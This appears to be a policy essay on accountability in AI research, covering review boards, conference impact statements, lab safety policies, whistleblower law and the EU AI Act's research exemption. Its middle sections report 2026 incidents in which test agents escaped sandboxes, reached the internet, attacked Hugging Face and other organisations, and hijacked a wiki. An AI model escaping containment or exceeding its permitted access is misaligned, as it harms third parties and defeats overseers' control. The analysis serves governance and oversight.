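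A government can restrict research even if researchers haven't promised to limit it themselves. The United States has done this by banning federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, but researchers have spent months waiting to learn what the ban covers. The NIH had an easier job in 1976 because the people who did the experiments had already written down which ones they would postpone and what precautions the others needed. An AI lab that wanted to follow their example would have to write down which training runs it would postpone and what precautions the others needed.

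## Impact statements and ethics review of research

AI labs have no duty to list their work's effects, but universities, conferences and funders already ask researchers to write about them. Conferences ask for impact statements, passages that describe a paper's possible effects on society. Some funders ask for a plan before they pay. Review boards at American universities, the oldest of these arrangements, deliberately exclude most effects on society.

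### What review boards may not consider

An institutional review board must approve research on human subjects before it starts, and it can refuse. Under the federal rule, 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), the board compares the risks to subjects with the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study is expected to produce. But it should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, among the risks.

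A national commission proposed this exclusion in the 1970s. When the health department asked for comments, a few people found it unclear and wanted it deleted, and a few others supported it. HHS (1981) kept it, explaining that boards should consider the risks of conducting the research, not its long-range effects "on public policy". The rule excludes much more than that explanation suggests. For example, it excludes the effects of a police force using a published method to track protesters, because the force is applying knowledge even if no policy has changed.

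The rule also treats good and bad consequences differently. A board counts the importance of the knowledge in a study's favour, often because of what people can do with it, but is not allowed to count the harm people could do with it. Hausman (2007), in *Third-Party Risks in Research*, observes that boards must therefore presume that scientific knowledge is good. He doubts that the rule's writers believed this, since humanity might be better off without nuclear weapons.

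In speeches, Gieryn's scientists drew this same line between producing knowledge and using it, but here it is an official instruction. A researcher can follow the whole procedure and never be asked about downstream risk. She may even conclude that somebody has checked for it, as did one computer scientist whom Do and colleagues interviewed.

Hausman still thinks the boards should stick to protecting research subjects. He describes a board at the University of Wisconsin that had to decide whether surgeons could put a monkey's liver into a dying patient. The patient had little to lose, but the transplant might have introduced a new infectious disease to humans. The board limited itself to the patient's risks only after hearing that other people knew about the wider danger.

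Hausman thinks a review board is the wrong body to judge such dangers. It can't make policy or coordinate with other boards, and it doesn't review equally risky research that involves no human subjects. Protecting people outside a study might also conflict with protecting its subjects. Outsiders haven't consented to anything, so they need a stricter standard than subjects do. When the harm comes from a study's findings, the people at risk should have some say, which a university committee can't give them. He concludes that outsiders seriously need protection, but that representative institutions should provide it.

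That is a good case for the exclusion if another body does the job, but for most AI research no such body exists. Much of it never reaches a review board, because training a model on data that identifies nobody does not count as human-subjects research. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), by SACHRP, the committee that advises the health department on research ethics, acknowledges that such work can harm groups. It assigns responsibility for preventing this harm to sponsors, institutions, investigators and journal editors, among others, which again raises Thompson's problem of many hands.

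SACHRP wants boards to protect some outsiders, such as a relative who might catch an infection from a subject. It proposes deciding which harms count by their "causal proximity", meaning how directly they follow from the research. Its example is a study of aggression in the younger brothers of teenage offenders. The board should consider whether the study will stigmatise the families, but not whether officials will use the results to put such families under surveillance, because that depends on a chain of later events.

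A remote harm can be easy to foresee, as SACHRP accepts, so a researcher could pass its test of causal proximity and still be negligent. Harm from capability research nearly always depends on other people's choices, so a board that used this test would clear almost all such research.

### What authors wrote in 2020

NeurIPS tried to fill part of this gap in 2020 by requiring every paper to include a statement on its potential effects, good and bad. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and researchers doing very theoretical work could write that the requirement did not apply. The rule prompted an argument in which Joseph Redmon announced that he had left computer vision.

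Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, and 10% of papers effectively opted out. The opt-out rate was 25% for theory and 24% for optimisation, but only 2% for applications. So three quarters of theory papers included a statement, even though the organisers had said they might not need one.

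Theorists may well have little to report, so their high opt-out rate is not alarming. The figures for computer vision, which Redmon had just left over concerns about military uses and privacy, are more worrying. Impact statements in that field averaged 166 words, compared with 223 for work on language (excluding one very long statement) and 265 for health.

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the language model it later developed into ChatGPT, had 4,337 words on broader impacts, more than 25 times the average length of such statements. The company had clearly thought about misuse and bias, but it kept building larger models. Even a long statement that shows researchers understand a risk can therefore be very poor evidence that they will hold back because of it.

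Ashurst and colleagues also counted words and found that synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement, synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times, and synonyms of "limitation" only 0.6 times. This measure is crude, because an author can use a negative word for the problem that her method solves. But Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) also found an imbalance when they read 300 randomly chosen statements and sorted their contents into themes for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. Some authors discussed both benefits and harms, some mentioned harms briefly, and some left them out.

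Many of the harms that authors did mention were technical. Authors warned that a method might fail if its assumptions were wrong, but did not always say who would be harmed. Others wrote that the consequences depended on the application and were therefore hard to discuss. One group acknowledged that using its work on real data might raise ethical questions, but called this "an indirect (and unpredictable) side-effect". These are the arguments that a tool is neutral and that its consequences can't be foreseen. The conference had created the section to make researchers look past them.

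Other authors did what the organisers wanted. Nanayakkara and colleagues mention one paper that examined the use of its method in parole decisions, and another that discussed the environmental impact of the models its authors had already trained. The requirement gave authors with something to say about consequences a place to say it, but had much less effect on those who didn't want to discuss them.

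The penalties were unclear too. According to the conference's answers to authors' questions, reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but the call for papers allowed rejection on ethical grounds. Nanayakkara and colleagues describe a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted to the conference. Respondents were nonchalant about the statement and saw it as a burden, and most had spent less than two hours on it.

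A separate ethics review had more effect on individual papers. The conference's chairs reported that 13 papers went through it that year. They rejected four and accepted seven on conditions, which in some cases meant removing a dataset. Removing a dataset changes the work, so it counts as taking responsibility, though under pressure. In a typical impact statement, researchers only express concern. The statement would count as disclosure if it described a specific danger that readers could not have learned of otherwise.

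### The rules in 2026

In 2021, after authors asked for more guidance and flexibility, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist on which authors indicated whether they had discussed potential negative effects on society. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook for authors and reviewers requires the checklist but not a section on broader impacts. Authors can discuss harm anywhere in the paper, including the supplementary material, but discussion in the main text uses some of the nine pages they have for their results. Answering "no" to a checklist question is typically not a reason for rejection.

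The conference also has a code of ethics, in which it mostly asks researchers to "consider" questions such as whether someone could use their work to injure people. It is much firmer in one sentence, where it refuses research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. Authors can tell whether they are breaking that rule, but it will rarely affect capability research, whose primary goal is nearly always something else.

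Parts of the code conflict in practice. Researchers should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, but they should also provide enough information for others to reproduce their results. Reproducibility is a responsibility that comes with the role of researcher, while preventing misuse is a general responsibility. A researcher who has found a cheap way to train a dangerous model may be unable to meet both.

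Technical reviewers can flag a paper for ethics review. Volunteers then review up to five papers each and advise the conference but do not make decisions, according to a call for volunteers by NeurIPS (2026). The chairs reject papers only in rare cases of gross violation, and in past cases they invited the authors to revise and resubmit. This is humane towards a student who has made a mistake, but it also means that authors risk little by writing as little as possible about their work's impact.

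ICML, another leading machine learning conference, still requires an impact statement, but it supplies a sentence authors can copy when the consequences of their work are well established. In it, they acknowledge many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". The organisers encourage authors to consider whether they have more to say, and warn that ethics reviewers will see the statement if someone flags the paper.

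Some authors, such as the inventors of a general optimiser like AdamW, could use ICML's sentence honestly. But someone who has found a way to make agents work for longer without supervision could use the same sentence, and a reader could not tell whether she had thought about the danger. She can therefore meet the requirement without considering the consequences, whereas an author who opted out in 2020 had to say so.

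ICML's *Research Ethics* guidelines contain a broader exemption. Authors should make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods, but they need not fully address every risk that arises when people apply a general-purpose method in "unforeseeable or speculative ways". The same wording appeared in ICML's *Publication Ethics* for 2025. Exempting unforeseeable harms is fair, but exempting speculative ones is much more generous, because early warnings are nearly always speculative. The biologists who asked for a moratorium in 1974 were working on a general-purpose method and had no demonstrated risk to cite.

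### Review before the money arrives

All these conference rules apply after researchers have finished the work, when they have least reason to change it. By contrast, *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes an ethics review that researchers had to complete before they could receive money from one of Stanford University's AI grant programmes.

Applicants added a short statement to their proposal that described the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to other parts of the world, and committed to ways of reducing them. The grant programme judged the science as usual. Then a panel of faculty from several disciplines read the statements for the projects the programme wanted to fund. The panel could approve a statement or send the researchers questions and suggestions, and the university released the money only after the process was complete.

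In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, 35 for small grants and six for large ones, and eventually supported all of them. It went back to the applicants on ten of the small proposals and all six large ones, or 39% of the total. Three of the small ones needed more than one round. The panel most often raised concerns about harm to minority groups, failure to involve the people affected, dual use and unrepresentative data.

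Every researcher who answered the follow-up survey was willing to go through the process again, and 58% felt it had influenced the design of their project. With so few respondents, the true share could plausibly be from 37% to 77%. The researchers were also reporting on themselves to colleagues who ran the scheme. "Influenced" might mean consulting patients before choosing what to build, or just rewording a paragraph. A one-year evaluation is also too short to show whether researchers kept their promises once they had the money.

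Even so, this is better evidence of changed conduct than anything from the conferences. The process probably worked because reviewers replied to applicants. A Stanford applicant could get a question from a philosopher or a doctor and had to answer it to receive funding, whereas an author who writes a vague impact statement for a conference usually hears nothing more about it.

A panel that approves everything may have no real power to refuse, or it may have fixed each problem through discussion. We can't tell which from the first year, because nobody submitted a project that the panel thought should not happen at all. University grants are also an easy place to start, since few applicants would abandon their research over an extra page and a conversation, and none had to slow down while a rival company went ahead.

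### Researchers without outside help

Industry researchers rarely need a grant, and their findings may go into a product within months. In *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact of Their Work*, Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2025) developed a template to help these researchers think through possible harm. They designed it with 25 industry researchers and 16 people with experience in impact assessments or responsible computing. They then tried it with 15 research interns and found both strengths and limitations.

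A template is useful for people who want to think about harm but don't know where to begin, like many participants in Do and colleagues' study. But interns' answers can't easily show whether a company would act on them, because an intern can fill in a form very well and still have no say over what her employer does with her method.

Templates and impact statements both rely on what authors already know about society. In *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025) studied who brings that knowledge to AI papers. They used a program to find sentences about ethical values or social problems in the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of about 102,000 papers from 2014 to 2024. Such sentences made up 20.9% of the text when the team included someone from the social sciences or humanities, compared with 7.8% when everyone was a computer scientist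 or engineer.

The mixed teams nevertheless account for a shrinking share of this writing. Teams with a social scientist or humanities scholar, and nobody from the natural sciences or medicine, produced 25.7% of the sentences about society in 2014 and 3.8% in 2024. The share from purely technical teams rose from 49.0% to 71.2%. Computer scientists may now see social problems as part of their job, which would be good news, but they may also be defining those problems in ways that suit their methods. The study counts a sentence on the need to detect hate speech as societal even if its authors have never talked to a forum moderator.

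The overall share of societal content rose and fell over the decade without a clear trend. If the statements that conferences began requiring in 2020 had changed how researchers thought about their work, some of that change might have appeared in their introductions. Markus and colleagues were not testing this, and most of the papers they collected were unrelated to NeurIPS, so the lack of a trend is only weak evidence that the requirement changed little beyond the statements themselves.

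### OpenAI delays GPT-2

The best-known attempt by a company to restrain itself came before any of these conference rules. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam or to impersonate others. It released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November.

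OpenAI used the nine months to study the risks with outside researchers, who looked at whether readers found the model's text credible and whether extremists could adapt the model. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI delayed publication because of what people might do with its work, so it took responsibility by the definition used here, even if it also enjoyed the attention. Some critics had called the delay a publicity stunt, and others complained that it kept academics from studying the model.

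The delay had a limited effect on what other people could do. In August, six months into the delay, two graduate students at Brown University released their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. They reasoned that if they could reproduce it, so could anyone who wanted to misuse it, which is the replaceability argument. Still, a developer can learn something in six months, and publishing in stages is a sensible response to the Collingridge dilemma because the developer can stop after any stage.

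Nobody can tell whether the staged release of GPT-2 prevented any harm. The lack of misuse may mean that the precautions worked or that the model was never very dangerous. The decision was also entirely OpenAI's. Its partners could advise it, but no outsider could have required a delay of any length.

### Which arrangements have force

The arrangements differ most in when they apply and in who can refuse.

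| | When it applies | Who can refuse | Outside expertise | Evidence of changed conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University review boards | Before research on human subjects | The board | At least one non-scientist and one member from outside the institution | None on long-range effects, which boards should not consider |
| NeurIPS | After the work is done | Program chairs, rarely | Volunteer ethics reviewers, if someone flags the paper | A few papers rejected or revised |
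| ICML | After the work is done | Program chairs, in extreme cases | An ethics committee, if someone flags the paper | Little, since a standard sentence may be enough |
| Stanford's review | Before the grant is paid | The grant programme | Faculty from several disciplines | 58% of respondents reported an influence on their design |
| GPT-2's staged release | After training, before full release | Only OpenAI | Research partners | A nine-month delay |

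Review boards have the best combination of timing and authority, but a federal rule bars them from considering downstream risk. Changing that rule wouldn't be enough by itself, for the reasons Hausman gives. A second body with similar authority, like the biosafety committees in biology, would be better. Stanford's panel is the closest equivalent in AI.

Some researchers object that such requirements produce empty compliance, and the evidence on impact statements mostly supports them. But requiring a statement is not necessarily pointless. The Stanford applicants also had to write one, and many of them said they changed something. They wrote their statements before starting the research, and people who controlled their funding read them.

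Another complaint, which Roger Grosse made in 2020, is that the assessors aren't qualified. This is a fair challenge to self-assessment and a good argument for panels like Stanford's. It also applies to the conferences' ethics reviews, because the technical reviewers largely decide which papers the ethics reviewers see. If the technical reviewers don't recognise a danger, nobody with the relevant knowledge may look at the paper.

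Small groups might also suffer, since a professor with two students can't hire an ethicist. The statements themselves seem to take little work, given that most respondents spent under two hours on one. All-academic teams opted out slightly more often than all-industry teams (11% against 7%), but only 122 papers came from all-industry teams, so the difference is weak evidence about the burden. A proper review takes much more time, most of it the reviewers'. If a panel had read all 1,898 NeurIPS papers from 2020 and gone back to authors as often as Stanford's did, it would have held about 740 conversations. A conference would therefore have to choose which papers to review this way, and general-purpose methods with large effects on what AI can do would be a better place to start than whatever a reviewer happens to flag.

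The most serious limitation is that none of these bodies can review work that a company keeps to itself. Even when a company submits a paper, a conference has little control. NeurIPS allows researchers to post their papers online before review, so a rejection denies them prestige but does not keep the method secret. OpenAI had already begun offering customers access to GPT-3 when NeurIPS accepted the GPT-3 paper, which had the longest impact statement of the year. In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 without needing approval from any conference reviewer or grant panel, and the technical report left out the model's size and how it was trained.

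## Company policies, whistleblower protection and law

A company's executives can stop it from training a model, and so can a government if the law allows it. Employees can also warn others about dangers, though they may lose their jobs. All of these could make a lab more careful, but they affect its employees differently. A rule that makes the company accountable for a danger may make its researchers less accountable, because they can say the danger is the company's responsibility.

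### How a frontier safety policy works

Frontier safety policies set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. If a model reaches a threshold in testing, the company adds safeguards, and someone senior decides whether they are good enough.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and it needs safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, and it needs safeguards during development. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the safeguards and can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protection. But under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations", and a board committee oversees the leadership's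 decisions.

The safety group can advise against a release but can't stop one, so responsibility rests mainly with the executives. A capability researcher has no part in the decision. She may conclude from the policy that she needn't think about the danger, because a group of senior people is doing it for her.

Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, had stricter written terms. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that promise on February 24, 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told *Time* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". This is the replaceability argument applied to a company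 instead of a researcher. It is a poor reason for dropping this particular promise, because a promise to pause only matters when pausing would hurt the company, and pausing hurts most when competitors are close.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on explanation. The company writes reports on the risks of its models, has outsiders review them, and sets out separately what it will do in relation to competitors. Its executives have more discretion but must account for how they use it, which is close to what Gardner means by responsibility. Anthropic revised the policy four more times between February and July. Frequent revisions help the policy keep up with the technology, but they make it hard for employees to hold the company to its promises.

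### Agents break out of their tests

OpenAI's and Anthropic's most serious incidents of the summer happened during testing, before there was any release to approve. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around the controls that kept them off the internet, shared their discoveries on a message board they had improvised inside the company's systems, and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that helped to investigate, counted about 1,200 agents that used the message board and about 700 that attacked Hugging Face. According to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), Anthropic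 then disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

Bengio often writes that AI systems "seek" or "try" things, but he adds that he doesn't intend this wording "to absolve AI developers of accountability". Although nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, OpenAI's own account includes several decisions that people made. The company ran the tests with weaker safeguards than its products have, and without the monitoring it used on many other runs. It also set the agents 898 tasks, 198 of which none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

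The person who designs such a test also decides, perhaps without noticing, what an agent should do when it gets stuck. OpenAI is now training agents to stop safely or to report that a task seems impossible. A researcher could have thought of this before July, but it would have seemed much less urgent.

An internal team at OpenAI had noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI as an organisation was probably negligent, because some of its staff had seen the problem, but it is harder to say which person was. The company names nobody but says where the information stopped being passed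 on, which is more useful to a reformer than the impersonal wording Thompson criticised in the September 11 report.

The labs had also received a more general warning in May, when METR published a review of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The review documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from sandboxes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. After that, none of the four companies could reasonably call a sandbox escape unforeseeable.

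### The pause and who can stop a run

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then stopped running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use the internet, and later resumed the work gradually. It also paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 18, its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI had also decided on August 7 that Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in the attack, might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no frontier lab had previously committed to slowing one of its own models for this reason.

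OpenAI's pause counts as taking responsibility, even though the company also had its reputation to protect after its agents attacked another firm. OpenAI also committed resources to its response. It estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work being monitored. Experts put the computing cost of the investigation at $4 million to $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that pacing means labs giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than waiting for a fixed period, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports. However, nobody outside OpenAI decides how much time is enough.

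A smaller change may matter more to individual researchers. When OpenAI's monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it now alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

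This gives particular employees both a duty and the power to carry it out, which the Safety Advisory Group lacks. A researcher who gets such an alert and lets the run continue can't say that someone else was dealing with it. But her power covers only that run, and she has no say over whether the company should build the model. Outsiders also can't tell how managers treat someone who halts an expensive run over a false alarm.

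### Outside investigators

OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate the agents' behaviour. METR (2026) says the visit was planned for two days at the end of July. It says OpenAI invited the investigators back twice in August, the second time to give them a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps in their data. Redwood Research says it received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and calls the exercise an excellent precedent.

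It is a good precedent, but the company chose to invite them and agreed what they could see. METR now wants independent investigations of the root causes of such incidents. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters draws a comparison with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as passenger flights. Küsters points out that the public knows only what the two companies were willing to disclose about the case.

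OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and posted about 18,000 messages there. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, and OpenAI confirmed it on September 5, although its leaders had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

The Next Web reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wants the law to require companies to publish what their engineers asked agents to do and what the agents then did. This would make individuals answer for more than any company policy does, since anyone could read a researcher's instructions. It would also give attackers a lot to study, so investigators might have to see the full records first, and the public might get a shorter version.

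### From the right to warn to legal protection

Employees may have to disclose a danger if their company won't. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried them weren't illegal.

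The signatories asked companies not to use agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, to support a culture of open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed. A company could grant these requests and later change its mind, but legislators have since turned some of them into legal rights.

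| | Who has protection | For reporting what | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's rules for AI developers | The state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or a similar employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem |
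| EU whistleblower directive, which covers the AI Act from August 2026 | Employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, the authorities, or the public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced in May 2025 | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI, failures to deal with a substantial and specific danger, or security lapses that could let foreigners steal the technology | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or people inside the company |

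California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway.

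Suppose a pretraining researcher had seen the agents' message board in May and her manager had told her to forget about it. SB 53's special protection probably wouldn't cover her, because handling safety incidents isn't her job. It would cover a colleague on the safety team, but he would still need reasonable cause to believe that the danger was on that enormous scale or that the company had broken the law. SB 53 wouldn't protect either of them for telling a journalist.

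The researcher could fall back on California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected violation. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so she could report a broken promise as a violation. But the company decides what to promise, and it can limit what its staff can report by promising less. OpenAI (2026) explains that its Frontier Governance Framework turns parts of its main policy into a public document that fits the new laws, while the main policy includes practices that go beyond those laws. An employee who sees the company abandon one of those extra practices may have nothing illegal to report, which is the problem the 2024 letter described.

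SB 53 therefore draws much the same line as the researchers who leave risk to the safety team. Its strongest protections for speaking out go to people whose job already includes safety, although capability researchers often see a problem first. The federal bill would cover both groups, as well as contractors. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

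There is little public evidence that anyone has used these laws. Starting in 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised figures on employees' reports every year. Most public warnings in 2026 came from people who had already left their companies. SB 53 doesn't protect such statements. The European directive sometimes does, but a researcher in San Francisco would probably find it hard to use. The laws may have led managers to listen to complaints that outsiders will never hear about, but there is no way to check this yet.

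### The European exemption for research

The *EU AI Act* (2024) exempts research in two ways. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but not "testing in real world conditions".

The definition of real-world testing makes it doubtful that the addition covers an agent that escapes into other people's computers, even though it looks as if it was written for that case. Article 3(57) defines such testing as temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that it meets the Act's requirements. OpenAI wasn't trying to do that when its agents reached Hugging Face. Read literally, the rule covers a company's deliberate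 tests in the world but not an accidental loss of control.

A company could also argue that it never put the model on the market, so the duties that come with doing so never began. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and Küsters thinks the Hugging Face attack probably falls outside it for this reason. Article 3(63) makes the argument easier because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before release.

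In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) proposes that the Act covers a model once a company uses it internally, unless the company built it only for scientific research. Testing before that point would stay exempt. This distinction is sensible, because a lab that lets a model write its code or train its successors is no longer just studying it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public. But the model behind the Hugging Face attack was a research model taking a test, so Pistillo's reading might exempt it both as research and as testing.

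The European Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use, including the two labs' testing, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He wants the law updated if the exemption covers such escapes. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that nobody can read the Act as leaving a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. Such a gap would be a bad result, but the Act could still contain one.

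California's SB 53 is clearer here. As Pistillo notes, it expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

Both labs gave the Commission documents voluntarily. Its AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Stanciuc reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December 2026 or slip to January. Officially, the Commission is still assessing their replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, which would get around the exemption.

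The exemption also affects whistleblowers, because the European directive protects people who report breaches of the Act. If pre-release testing is exempt, an employee who reports reckless testing may not be reporting a breach. In that case, her protection would depend on whether she had reasonable grounds to think it was one.

*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that scientists who post code and models online alongside their papers may have to meet the same requirements as Meta or Google, without the time, money or expertise to do so. If so, a doctoral student who shares a harmless model could have more legal duties than a company testing its most dangerous model internally. Drawing the line at release makes less sense now that a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has access to it.

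### Companies pay, and individuals rarely do

The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 also lets it request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and The Next Web points out that it can fine a provider that refuses corrective measures. Barry Scannell, a lawyer, understated these powers when he told MLex that the Commission can only issue fines and can't keep a model off the market. In California, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, but neither this penalty nor the Commission's fines fall on researchers.

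Ordinary liability law has much the same result. Someone harmed by a careless employee can usually sue the employer, which has more money, and California employers must normally cover losses their staff incur in doing their jobs. American computer crime law mainly punishes people who break into systems intentionally, and no researcher intended the attack on Hugging Face. So a researcher could be negligent in Douglas's sense and face no legal consequences, though she might lose her job.

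There are good reasons to make the company pay. It decides how much to spend on monitoring and how fast to go, and it can compensate a victim. A researcher who feared personal ruin might also hide her mistakes. In the US, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional errors to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, because regulators would rather know about the errors. An AI lab likewise needs its staff to be open about their mistakes.

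But when the company is liable, the people in charge can easily treat fines as a cost of doing business. American law addresses this in accounting by requiring chief executives to personally certify their companies' financial reports, and one who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison. A similar rule for AI could require an executive to certify, before a major training run, that the company has followed its safety framework. This would fit Thompson's proposal to make named people responsible for an organisation's design, and it would put the burden on someone with the power to stop the run.

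Licensing holds engineers lower in the hierarchy responsible too. In 1981, two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people. Missouri revoked the licences of the two engineers responsible for the structural design, Jack Gillum and Daniel Duncan. The steel fabricator was involved in the fatal design change, but the drawings carried Gillum's seal, and an engineer who seals a drawing is responsible for it. The seal also gives engineers some power, because builders can't go ahead without it.

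Licensing depends on knowledge that the profession shares. Other engineers could calculate how much weight the walkways would hold, but nobody can yet calculate whether a training run will produce agents that deceive people. A licensing board would therefore have no agreed standard for revoking a researcher's licence. American engineering boards introduced a licensing exam in software engineering in 2013, but dropped it in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it. Most states also exempt engineers who work for manufacturers, so copying the existing system could leave out the people who build frontier models.

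Containment is a better candidate, since security engineers can inspect a sandbox and agree on many of its faults. A licensed engineer could certify that a test environment was fit for a model with known hacking abilities, and refuse if it wasn't. OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws, so a certificate might not have stopped them, but the engineer would at least have had to ask why the monitoring was off.

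### Objections to binding rules

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have let the attorney general sue a developer whose carelessness led to a catastrophe. Fei-Fei Li, a computer vision researcher at Stanford, objected that the bill would hold original developers liable for other people's misuse of their models, even though they can't predict every use. OpenAI argued that rules for frontier AI should come from the federal government instead of the states. The governor vetoed the bill.

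Li's objection combines the arguments that tools are neutral and that their effects can't be foreseen, and it has the same limits. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and a company that spends that much can afford to look for the obvious dangers. Li later helped lead a state working group that recommended transparency and whistleblower protection. SB 53 included both but left out the earlier bill's liability provisions, so developers have to disclose more about their risks but don't have to pay more when harm occurs. That may be the most that researchers and companies would accept.

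OpenAI's wish for federal rules is reasonable in principle, because differing state laws are a nuisance and AI is used across state borders. But a company that opposes a state law for this reason should be working hard for a federal one, because otherwise it is in effect preferring no law.

Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025, citing legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the Act. The disagreement over the research exemption suggests that Meta was partly right about the uncertainty. Companies also object that legislators are too slow for the technology. Anthropic went through five versions of one policy in five months, which supports this objection, as does the NIH's experience with its recombinant DNA guidelines. A legislature can address the problem by writing the duty into law, for example to contain a model under test, and leaving the technical standard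 to a body that can update it.

### The October letter

More than 400 scientists called for an international AI regulator in a letter on October 13, 2026. Nichols (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that it would standardise how labs contain their models and keep a record of containment failures. Labs would report every such failure, and the reports would eventually become public. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter, said it grew out of conversations among AI and security researchers who were worried about models escaping during tests.

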